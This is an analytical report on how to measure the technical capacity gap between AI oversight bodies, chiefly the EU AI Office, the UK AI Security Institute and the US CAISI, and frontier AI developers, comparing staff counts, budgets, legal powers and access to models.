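# Measuring the technical capacity gap between AI regulators and AI developers

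## What the capacity gap is and how it can be measured

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to examine frontier developers, the companies that build some of the most capable AI models. Some of these oversight bodies can only test models and give advice. Others are regulators, with legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. Legislators who vote on the budget or powers of such a body need to know whether it can tell if a model is as safe as its developer claims.

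Regulators often cannot independently verify developers' safety claims, or nobody knows whether they can. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. Government bodies in the UK and the United States do test models, but with the developers' consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) therefore overstates the problem in the United States when it asserts that safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they have picked.

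Suppose a developer claims that its model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. To check this, an oversight body has to get hold of the model, preferably a version without the filters that block dangerous answers. It needs biologists and engineers who can design a test that a dangerous model would fail, and enough computing power to run it. Then someone has to judge what the result is worth, which is probably the hardest part. If the testers find nothing, either the model is harmless or the testers were not good enough to bring the danger out, and to an outsider the two cases look the same. The method is itself unsettled. US officials were still asking for public comments in November 2026 on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, "SI" is the Trump administration's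 term for AI, and "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from AI help.)

### A shortfall against a stated standard

The capacity gap is how far an oversight body's capacity falls short of a stated standard. The standard may be the capacity of developers, the capacity of a peer body in another country, or what the body needs to carry out its own legal tasks. The size of the gap depends heavily on the standard, but people who complain about the gap often don't state which one they are using.

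A hypothetical regulator employs 40 technical staff, meaning people who build, test or analyse AI systems. The law requires it to evaluate four models a year, and each evaluation takes ten people working full time for a year. The regulator therefore has no gap relative to its tasks, but it is outnumbered fifty to one by a developer it oversees, which employs 2,000 technical staff. If parliament then raises the requirement to twelve evaluations a year, the regulator is 80 people short, even though neither its staff nor the developer's has changed.

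A change in a regulator's mandate can change its capacity gap. The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk and leaves most of the enforcement to national authorities. In 2026 an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor. This reduced the national authorities' immediate gap without any new hiring. The European Commission's original proposal for the package, however, would have added to the duties of its own enforcers by having them supervise AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argued that these extra duties would compound an existing shortage of resources.

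The Act also sets its own legal standard. Under *Article 70*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, each member state must give its national authorities "adequate" technical, financial and human resources. These authorities must have enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and several other fields. Member states must reassess these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate. The standard contains no number, so two states of similar size could both report adequate resources with very different staffs, and neither would obviously be wrong.

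### From inputs to outcomes

Capacity is hard to observe directly, so people measure what comes before or after it. Inputs give an organization abilities, those abilities let it produce outputs, and the outputs are supposed to bring about outcomes.

Inputs are resources. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, advertises four: technical staff, annual funding, priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources, and access to models before their public release. Abilities are what the staff can do with these resources, such as designing a test that a model cannot cheat on or getting past a safeguard that the developer believes is sound. Outputs are finished work, including model evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves), flaws found and orders issued. Outcomes are changes in the world, such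 as fewer serious incidents.

Oversight can fail at any stage. A regulator may have money but fail to recruit, or recruit well but have no model to test. It may also run an excellent evaluation that the developer ignores. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a public body and the company assess a model differently. Outcomes alone are also a weak measure of capacity, because incidents may fall when developers become more careful or rise when more people use AI, whatever the regulator did.

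The usual ways of measuring capacity sit at different points on the chain, and each tends to bring its own standard with it.

| Way of measuring | Place on the chain | Usual standard |
|---|---|---|
| Counting technical staff | Inputs | Developers or peer bodies |
| Comparing budgets | Inputs | Developers' spending |
| Costing a mandate | Inputs needed for a given set of outputs | The body's own legal tasks |
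| Borrowing ratios from nuclear power, aviation, medicines or finance | Inputs | Regulators of older industries |
| Asking regulators about their readiness | Abilities, as the staff see them | The body's own tasks |
| Outside audits and scored reviews | Abilities and outputs | The auditor's criteria |
| Counting evaluations, flaws found or orders | Outputs | Peer bodies or legal tasks |
| Government AI readiness indices | Mainly inputs, for a whole country | Other countries |

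Nothing in the table measures outcomes. Measuring them requires comparing regulators' resources with what later happened in the industries they oversaw, and AI oversight is too new to have much of a record. Inputs are the easiest things to count but the furthest from what the legislator wants to know, which largely explains why arguments about capacity so often become arguments about headcount.

### Validity and reliability

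A measure is valid if it tracks what it is meant to track, which here is competence. It is reliable if two people who apply it separately get the same number.

A count of completed evaluations has limited validity as a measure of a testing body's technical capacity. The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That number is impressive as a sign of access and activity, but it doesn't show how long each evaluation took, what the testers found, or whether they would have caught a dangerous ability if a model had one. A body that ran 40 quick question-and-answer tests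 would report the same number as one that spent months attacking each of 40 models.

Published findings would help an outsider tell those two bodies apart, but they have become scarcer. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried an Associated Press report from November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why it no longer published reports on AI systems. The draft guidance on uplift came out about two weeks after that story, but it describes methods and does not replace published results.

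Headcounts can also be unreliable when it is unclear who should be counted. The AI Security Institute advertises "100+ technical staff" without defining "technical". One person might count only researchers and engineers who work on models, while another might add the data scientist on the policy team, the security engineer who looks after the office network, and people on loan from universities. Two honest counts could easily differ by dozens. The plus sign adds to the uncertainty because it sets no upper limit.

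A measure can also be reliable but nearly useless for assessing technical capacity. EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a single point of contact for the AI Act. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) found eight of the 27 on the Commission's list in March 2026. The count is reliable because anyone reading the list at the time would have got the same number. It shows that many governments were late with an administrative step, but not whether the eight had anyone who could examine an AI system. Some of the other 19 may have had good engineers but slow ministries.

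### Who may compel and who can only ask

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only body that can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its powers to demand documents, evaluate models and fine providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules started to apply to newly marketed models. The office can also require a provider to correct a fault or reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", but it made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

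An evaluation is a bigger step than a request for documents. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model when the documents it has received are not enough to judge compliance. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

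The national authorities under the Act deal mostly with AI systems, which are the products people and firms use, and much less with the underlying models. Each member state needs at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that check high-risk systems before sale, and one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market. According to Marcelin, the market surveillance authority's powers include requesting documents, evaluating systems and imposing fines.

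The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) relies on developers' goodwill for early access to their models and cannot compel it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says the institute "is not a regulator". An amendment to a cyber security bill, which the government proposed in October 2026, could change this. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the plan, says the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The committee's report, published a month after the proposal, still counted the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap.

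CAISI also can only ask developers to cooperate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards. The White House's presidential order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) told agencies to design a wider scheme in which developers may give the government up to 30 days with certain models before other trusted partners receive them. Under the order, this part cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, or if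 the review is too short to find the risks. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the review is long enough, because the administration finished the framework in August but had not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on it in September.

### Why power and capacity need separate measures

In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), which draws on press reports. The institute's people were no less skilled during that time, and a count of its staff, budget or computing power would have shown no change, yet a foreign government's request had put its most valued work at risk.

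The AI Office risks the opposite problem, which is having access it lacks the capacity to use. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can even require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. But an evaluator who receives the weights of a frontier model needs machines that can run it, security good enough to prevent its theft, and a fair idea of what to look for. Christoph, writing before the powers began, judged the office significantly under-resourced for its mandate and the supply of qualified outside evaluators even more limited. The independence rules may reduce that supply further, because the Commission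 must take into account any contract an expert has had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months, and many of the people who know these models best have such contracts.

In the United States, the ability to test models and the power to compel developers belong partly to different bodies. CAISI tests models but cannot compel anyone. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models the new scheme covers, and the Congressional Research Service mentions in passing that the administration required Anthropic, a frontier developer, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A reader who looked only at CAISI's mandate would therefore underestimate what the US government can do to a developer. But one can infer little from that power about whether the officials who used it had good technical evidence.

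A single score that mixes power and capacity would hide which of the two a regulator lacks. If an index scored each out of ten and added them, a body with nine for power and three for capacity would tie with one that had the reverse. The first needs engineers and the second needs a statute, so a legislator who relied on the total could easily supply the wrong one.

Access to models is hard to classify because it is an input, like staff or money, and may also be a legal right. It makes sense to record separately how deep the access goes and whether the developer can withdraw it. CAISI's access scores well on depth because, according to NIST, developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. It scores badly on reliability because developers provide that access under voluntary agreements.

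## Counting technical staff

Anyone counting an oversight body's staff has to make several decisions first, and published figures rarely come with an explanation of them.

### What to count

A staff count usually depends most on whether it covers the whole body or only the people who do the work in question. Early in 2025 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote that the EU AI Office had around 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. He put the UK institute's staff at over 150 and concluded that the UK had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight. His ratio compares all of the UK institute's staff with only part of the AI Office's. Comparing total staff gives a ratio of less than two to one. Voss had a reason for his comparison, since the UK institute worked only on advanced AI while the AI Office also promotes the use of AI in industry.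 Still, the 150 presumably included policy and operations staff as well as engineers.

Counting heads gives a different answer from counting full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time for a year. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) compare the AI Office's 125 staff in late 2025 with a goal of 140 FTE and find the office just short. If 20 of those 125 people worked half time, the office had 115 FTE and was short by 25 rather than 15. The difference between headcount and FTE is much larger for outside experts. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the AI Office's supervision of models, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If each gave two days a month, the panel would add up to about six FTE.

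A count may also include unfilled posts. For example, Gardhouse and colleagues report that Germany's draft law proposed 100 FTE for its national AI authority. A count on a single day can reasonably combine permanent employees, contract staff and experts on loan from other employers, since they can all do the same work this year. But a legislator who wants to know what the body will be able to do in three years needs a separate figure for each group.

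The hardest part of counting technical staff is deciding who is technical. Staff can be classified by degree, job title, past work or current task, and the same person may count as technical by one measure but not another. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, so she is technical by title but perhaps not by past work. Current task is probably the best measure for judging whether a body can test a model, because someone with a doctorate in machine learning who now writes briefings for ministers adds little to the testing. It is also the hardest for outsiders to determine, so published counts mostly rely on titles and backgrounds.

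### The EU AI Office in 2026

Several counts of the AI Office's staff appeared in 2026, ranging from 36 to more than 140.

The best-sourced count of technical staff at the European Commission's AI Office comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. She was replying to a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported the reply in late May or early June. The office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, and Virkkunen added that most had a technical background, often in cybersecurity. She most likely meant the safety unit, which would put at least 21 people with technical backgrounds there. If she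 meant the whole office, the total would be more than 70.

In the same spring, the European Commission's official web page *European AI Office* still listed "more than 125" staff, a figure journalists had already used in September 2025. This was still true, but the office had at least 140 staff by then, so anyone who relied on the page would have understated its size by at least 15 people.

Lower numbers appeared just before the office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. On 28 July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit, which is probably the AI safety unit under another name. At the end of July, Politis, a Cypriot newspaper, reported a combined 71 people in the unit for regulation and compliance and the unit for risks from the most advanced models. The two figures are consistent if the compliance unit had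 35 people, but neither is easy to reconcile with Virkkunen's "over 40" in the safety unit. People may have left, or the lower count may have excluded assistants or trainees. In late September, the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

People also drop the labels from staff counts as they repeat them. By September, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders, was describing the 36 as the entire inspection team at European level, without mentioning the compliance unit. It set that figure beside a call from eight think tanks for 160 staff by 2030.

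Politis reported that the Commission had advertised contract positions and expected about 40 to become available across the two units during 2027. In *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, an Associated Press story from 31 July, McNeil (2026) described an expansion by "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. These may well be the same posts, so a reader of the second story could easily count the 38 people as current staff when most of them might not start until 2027.

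The table compares these counts with the roughly 100 technical staff at UK AISI and the 2,000 at the hypothetical developer described earlier. It uses 140, 40 and 100 for the figures given as "more than 140", "over 40" and "100+".

| People counted at the AI Office | Date of figure | Count | Compared with UK AISI's 100 technical staff | Developer's staff for each person counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
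| Whole office | May or June 2026 | 140 | 40 more | 14 |
| Safety and compliance units, with posts expected in 2027 | July 2026 | 111 | 11 more | 18 |
| Safety and compliance units | July 2026 | 71 | 29 fewer | 28 |
| Safety unit, higher figure | May or June 2026 | 40 | 60 fewer | 50 |
| Safety unit, lower figure | July 2026 | 36 | 64 fewer | 56 |
| Safety unit, technical backgrounds only (minimum) | May or June 2026 | 21 | 79 fewer | 95 |

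Depending on which row is used, the AI Office has either comfortably more staff than the British institute or about a fifth as many, and the gap with the developer changes almost sevenfold. The first row is plainly unfair to the British institute because it compares lawyers, economists and assistants in Brussels with researchers and engineers in London.

Which row to use depends on the task. For enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, 71 is probably the fairest headcount, since a case against a developer needs lawyers as well as testers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that exactly how the two units divide responsibility is unclear, which is another reason to count both. For testing a model, the more relevant figure is the number of people in the safety unit who can do the testing, which could be anywhere from about 20 to about 40. That is a small group for the range of risks it has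 to cover. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has 30 staff and looks almost entirely at the risks from AI agents, which act with little human supervision. The AI Office has to cover those risks along with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and threats to fundamental rights.

### The British and American testing bodies

UK AISI had around 250 staff in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The technical share was therefore 36 percent. The hypothetical developer outnumbers the whole institute by eight to one and its technical staff by 22 to one.

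Britain's AI Security Institute currently reports "100+ technical staff" and seems to define them mainly by past work, since it describes their experience in industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories. Because the institute lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, this figure is more useful than a total for the whole body.

In autumn 2025, the British institute had about twice as many people as the AI Office in Brussels, 250 against 125. The institute had 90 technical staff, more than three times the 27 "technology specialists" the AI Office had recruited in two hiring rounds in 2024. This comparison is rough because the 27 are hires under one job title. The figure leaves out engineers who joined in other ways, and some of the 27 may have left.

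CAISI, the American testing center, is harder to place in such a comparison, partly because it is unclear who belongs to it. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026 calls it "tiny". In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. If the Commerce Department still pays them, they would appear in a count based on payroll but not in one based on who reports to the center's director. If the center had 30 staff, these three would be a tenth of them and probably a larger share of its experience.

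CAISI also gets technical work from people it does not employ. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that Scale AI published under a partnership with CAISI to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. The people at Scale who built it are not counted as government staff. A small body with good partners can therefore do more than one would expect from its headcount, provided it has someone who can judge the quality of the partners' tests.

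### Doctorates as a measure of expertise

Defining "technical" by degree has one advantage over the other definitions, because personnel departments already record degrees. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) used such records to compare US federal agencies in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They were looking for existing regulators that might hold lessons for AI regulation, and scored agencies on five variables, including expertise. To measure expertise, they calculated the share of each agency's employees with a doctorate or higher, using the March 2023 edition of FedScope, the government's personnel database.

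The following agencies came out in the top 5 percent.

| Agency | Share of staff with at least a doctorate |
|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 37.4% |
| Health and Human Services Department | 20.8% |
| Federal Reserve | 19.2% |
| National Foundation on the Arts and the Humanities | 14.4% |
| NASA | 13.9% |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | 13.2% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 12.8% |

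The National Science Foundation, which tops the list, and the arts and humanities foundation, in fourth place, are not regulators. Anderson-Samways and colleagues say both should plausibly be discounted. More seriously, the measure does not distinguish between fields, as the arts foundation's rank shows. It would count a regulator's expert on medieval law the same as its expert on neural networks.

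Some well-known regulators have no score of their own because the personnel data were too coarse. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, is counted only as part of the Department of Health and Human Services, whose high score may largely reflect staff who do no regulatory work. The Federal Aviation Administration has no expertise score at all. As a check, the researchers asked five specialists in US regulation which agencies made strong use of expertise. Three named the Environmental Protection Agency and two named the Food and Drug Administration. These answers mildly support the measure, but five interviews are weak evidence, and the researchers warn against treating the scores as definitive rankings.

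The Securities and Exchange Commission ranked first for fines against large companies but only reached the 73rd percentile for expertise. Perhaps it needs lawyers and accountants more than people with doctorates. Fines are an imperfect sign of good enforcement, as the study acknowledges, but the example suggests that the kind of expert an agency needs depends on its job.

A doctorate count also misses outside experts, such as the AI Office's panel of 60, and the share of staff with doctorates doesn't reflect an agency's size. By that share, an agency of 100 people with 13 doctorates would rank above one of 15,000 with 1,900. In AI, some of the people best at breaking a model's safeguards learned to do it in security work and may have no doctorate. A doctorate from 2010 is also poor evidence that its holder can test a model from 2026.

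An alternative is to add up the years that staff have worked in developers' laboratories. The think tank CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* credited the British institute with hiring more than 50 years' worth of technical experience from frontier laboratories within three months of its founding. This measure is closer to the skills that matter, and it partly reflects seniority. But ten people with five years each and fifty people with one year each produce the same total. This experience also goes out of date, probably within a few years of the person leaving the laboratory.

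### Vacancies, seniority and turnover

A headcount gives every person the same weight, so losing a leader barely changes it. The AI Office's safety unit had no head from June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. The rules on general-purpose models began to apply during those 18 months. Delescluse brought two decades of experience in digital policy, which may be what the job needs, but a count based on past technical work would exclude him even though he heads the office's most technical unit.

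The Commission also took a long time to fill the post of lead scientific adviser, who guides the office's scientific work, particularly the testing and evaluation of models. It advertised the post in late 2024. Euronews (2025) reported that recruitment was still under way in May 2025, less than three months before the new rules took effect. The post was still vacant that December. By late July 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. In a headcount, the two vacancies make a difference of only two people out of about 125.

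Transformer traced the slow hiring to several causes. The process took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission requires its staff to be EU citizens, and political pressure to balance nationalities shrinks the pool further. UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. The office attracted people from Google, Oxford and UK AISI, but at least two of its staff moved to UK AISI in 2025.

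Pay is another obstacle. Gardhouse and colleagues found that base salaries for senior technical roles ranged from $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office and from $126,000 to $175,000 at UK AISI. METR offered $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles, and leading AI companies paid $241,000 to $422,000 in their European offices, excluding shares. The company figures are approximate because they come from websites where employees report their own pay. EU staff pay little tax, which narrows the difference in take-home pay. Even so, the top of the AI Office's range is below the bottom of the range at UK AISI, which is also publicly funded.

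Hiring tends to fall short of plans. In September 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In November it planned to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting for testing AI systems), according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. By the following May or June, Virkkunen reported "more than 140" staff, an increase of about 15 in eight or nine months. The totals don't show whether many posts stayed unfilled or new hires replaced people who had left. If people had left, the office was probably also losing staff who had learned the work, which can't be seen from a stable headcount.

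CAISI's turnover has been in its leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in office, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center still had no permanent leader in November. Developers have to trust it with unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and that trust presumably depends a good deal on who runs it.

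### The developers' side of the ratio

A ratio also requires a count of the developer's staff, which involves the same decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic employ salespeople, lawyers and support staff as well as researchers, so their total headcounts overstate the number of people who build models. By contrast, a count of Google DeepMind's own researchers leaves out much of the technical work behind its models, because other parts of Google supply it with chips, data centres and security.

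A public letter gives a rough lower bound on the combined staff of several AI companies. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government in July 2026 for ways to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories outnumber the whole AI Office by about eight to one and its safety and compliance units by 16 to one. The true ratios must be higher, because not every employee signed. But the figure cannot be split into research staff and others, such as marketing staff, and it gives no ratio for any single developer.

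The group at a developer that matters most to a regulator may be quite small. If the task is to check a company's tests for biological risk, the relevant comparison is between the regulator's biologists and the people who designed those tests. The company's thousands of other employees hardly matter. A ratio of total staff therefore makes the regulator look weaker than it is for that task. The ratio is a better guide to how much new material the developer can produce for the regulator to examine.

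### When AI systems do the work

Even that use of headcount is becoming unreliable, because the amount of work a company can do depends less and less on how many people it employs. AI systems now write much of the code at frontier developers, and Anthropic has reported shifting a growing share of its development work to AI, according to an essay that Uuk summarises.

The same hypothetical developer, with 2,000 technical staff, outnumbers a regulator with 40 by 50 to one. If AI triples what each of the developer's employees can produce, and the developer then cuts its technical staff to 1,000, the headcount ratio falls to 25 to one. But those 1,000 people now do the work of 3,000 at the old rate, so if the regulator's staff work as before, the ratio adjusted for productivity rises to 75 to one.

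Giving the regulator the same AI tools would help, but it might not restore the original ratio, because the tools may speed up a smaller share of the regulator's work. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest takes the same time, total output rises by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Suppose the developer's engineers spend 60 percent of their time writing code and AI makes that part ten times faster. Their output rises by a factor of about 2.2. If the regulator's evaluators spend only 30 percent of their time on code, and the rest on designing tests, negotiating access and judging results, the same tool raises their output by a factor of about 1.4. With staff numbers unchanged, the ratio rises from 50 to one to about 79 to one.

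These percentages are invented, and a regulator could instead gain more than the developer by automating model evaluation. Much of that work consists of running large numbers of tests, which AI agents may do very well. The regulator also doesn't need to match everything the developer produces if it only examines a few finished models.

AI labour requires computing power, and Gardhouse and colleagues found the AI Office's strategy for obtaining it unclear, whereas UK AISI has priority access to national supercomputers. Confidentiality also limits which AI tools a regulator can use, because it can't safely paste one developer's secrets into a rival's chatbot. It could use the developer's own model, but then it would be relying on help from the system it is examining. Forty evaluators with secure machines and AI tools they can trust may be able to do far more than forty with neither, but the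 staff count would be the same for both groups.

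## Comparing oversight budgets with developer spending

Spending is more practical to compare than headcount in one respect, because salaries, computing time and contractors' fees can all be added into one total. But deciding what to include in that total is about as hard as deciding which staff count as technical.

### Building the ratio

A budget ratio divides an oversight body's money by a developer's spending over the same period:

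*R* = (*A* + *L* + *K* − *N*) / *D*

Here *A* is the money a legislature or ministry gives the body for the period. *L* is the part of any loan or transfer that the body can spend in that period, and *K* is the value of anything it gets free, such as time on a public supercomputer. *N* is the money it spends on work other than the oversight in question. *D* is the developer's spending, or the part of it that the comparison covers. If *R* is 0.01, the body has one dollar for every hundred the developer spends.

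The choice of *D* usually matters most. Frontier developers seldom publish their spending in convenient categories, so the example below uses the hypothetical developer with 2,000 technical staff and assumes it spends $24 billion a year. All of the developer's figures are invented. The oversight body is UK AISI, which has a planned budget of £60 million (about $80 million) for 2026/27. The other terms in the numerator are zero for now.

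| Developer spending counted | Invented amount per year | UK AISI's budget to the developer's spending |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $24 billion | 1 to 300 |
| Research and development | $16 billion | 1 to 200 |
| Computing power for training | $8 billion | 1 to 100 |
| Safety work | $400 million | 1 to 5 |

Total spending gives the largest ratio, but it includes sales staff and the data centres that serve customers, which no regulator needs to match. Research and development spending is closer to the work that produces new models. Training costs give some indication of how fast more capable models may arrive, but very little of how many people a regulator needs to examine them.

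Safety spending pays for the work most like an oversight body's, but it is the easiest figure for a developer to adjust. One company might count the engineers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests and the guards at its data centres, while another counts only the researchers who test for dangerous abilities. The ratio can also improve because a developer cuts its safety spending, which would leave the public worse off. If the hypothetical developer halved its safety budget to $200 million, the ratio would go from 1:5 to 1:2.5.

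The budget figure needs similar care. The AI Security Institute says its work includes more than £15 million in grant funding, so some of UK AISI's money goes to others. If it paid out £15 million of that in a single year, subtracting the grants to measure only what its own staff can do would change the first ratio in the table to one to 400. But the institute also has priority access to public computers that its budget may not cover. If it gave no grants and used £60 million worth of computing time in a year, adding that to its budget would make the ratio one to 150.

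An oversight body also oversees more than one developer. If five companies of the same size all sent their models to UK AISI, their combined spending would be 1,500 times its budget. Comparing figures from different years can also distort the gap when spending grows quickly. If a developer doubles its spending every year, comparing this year's public budget with last year's company accounts makes the gap look half as large as it is.

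### CAISI's $10 million, $15 million and $27 million

Some sources give CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, as $10 million, and others give it as about $15 million. Congress appropriated the smaller amount. The statement that accompanied the spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for expanding NIST's AI work through CAISI. In a letter to congressional appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups treat the $10 million as part of the $55 million, so counting all of NIST's AI research as oversight would make the budget more than five times as large.

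The other $5 million comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies and lent a total of $10 million for fiscal 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, evidently counts half of the loan in each year and adds it to the appropriation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gets its $15 million from the same two parts. The fund made the loan before CAISI had its present name and mandate, and for a narrower purpose, mainly building evaluation tools and testing models. The Institute for Progress includes the loan because that work fits what CAISI does now, which seems reasonable.

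Still, a loan is a poor guide to what a body can afford in the long run. If CAISI has to repay the money, its extra capacity in 2026 will come out of a later budget. Repayment came up in June 2026, when Representative Lofgren offered and then withdrew an amendment that would have authorized "reimbursement of loans", according to the House Science Committee Republicans. An appropriation doesn't guarantee spending either. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented to NIST's advisers, includes a calendar with a stage at which the executive branch reviews the agency's spending plan for the year.

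The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. The Institute for Progress splits this into a base of $11 million and an increase of $16 million, which would pay for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress in the US and abroad.

In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization sets out what Congress may later appropriate but supplies no money. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needs. Transformer attributes the $20 million to a House rule that stops bills from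 authorizing more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The figure may therefore reflect procedure more than any judgement of the center's work.

As of mid-November 2026, Congress does not seem to have enacted a full-year budget for fiscal 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), which would fund the Commerce Department, including NIST, went to the full House in May. But six weeks into the fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing its own version from a draft dated 12 November. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and does not mention CAISI.

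When Congress is late with appropriations, it normally passes a stopgap law that holds agencies near the previous year's level. CAISI would then have about $10 million a year, a third less than in 2026, because the loan covered only 2025 and 2026. A reader who saw only the $27 million request would think the center's budget was growing quickly.

### What the £360 million covers

The best source for UK AISI's budget is a table of research spending plans from its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (£240 million over those four years). The department warns that actual spending may differ. According to a footnote, the money is to "maintain current operations". A flat £60 million would buy a little less each year as prices rise.

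In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute but did not specify the period. The institute's annual budget would rise to £90 million if the money were spread evenly over the four years of the department's plan, or to £100 million if it were spread evenly over three years starting in 2027/28.

The larger figure of £360 million comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which described the institute as "backed by" that sum and gave no years. It can't be an annual budget, since it is six times what the department planned for 2026/27. It is probably a total over several years, but the government's figures do not show which years. The budget for 2025/26 and the four-year plan add up to £306 million, or £406 million with the institute's initial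 £100 million.

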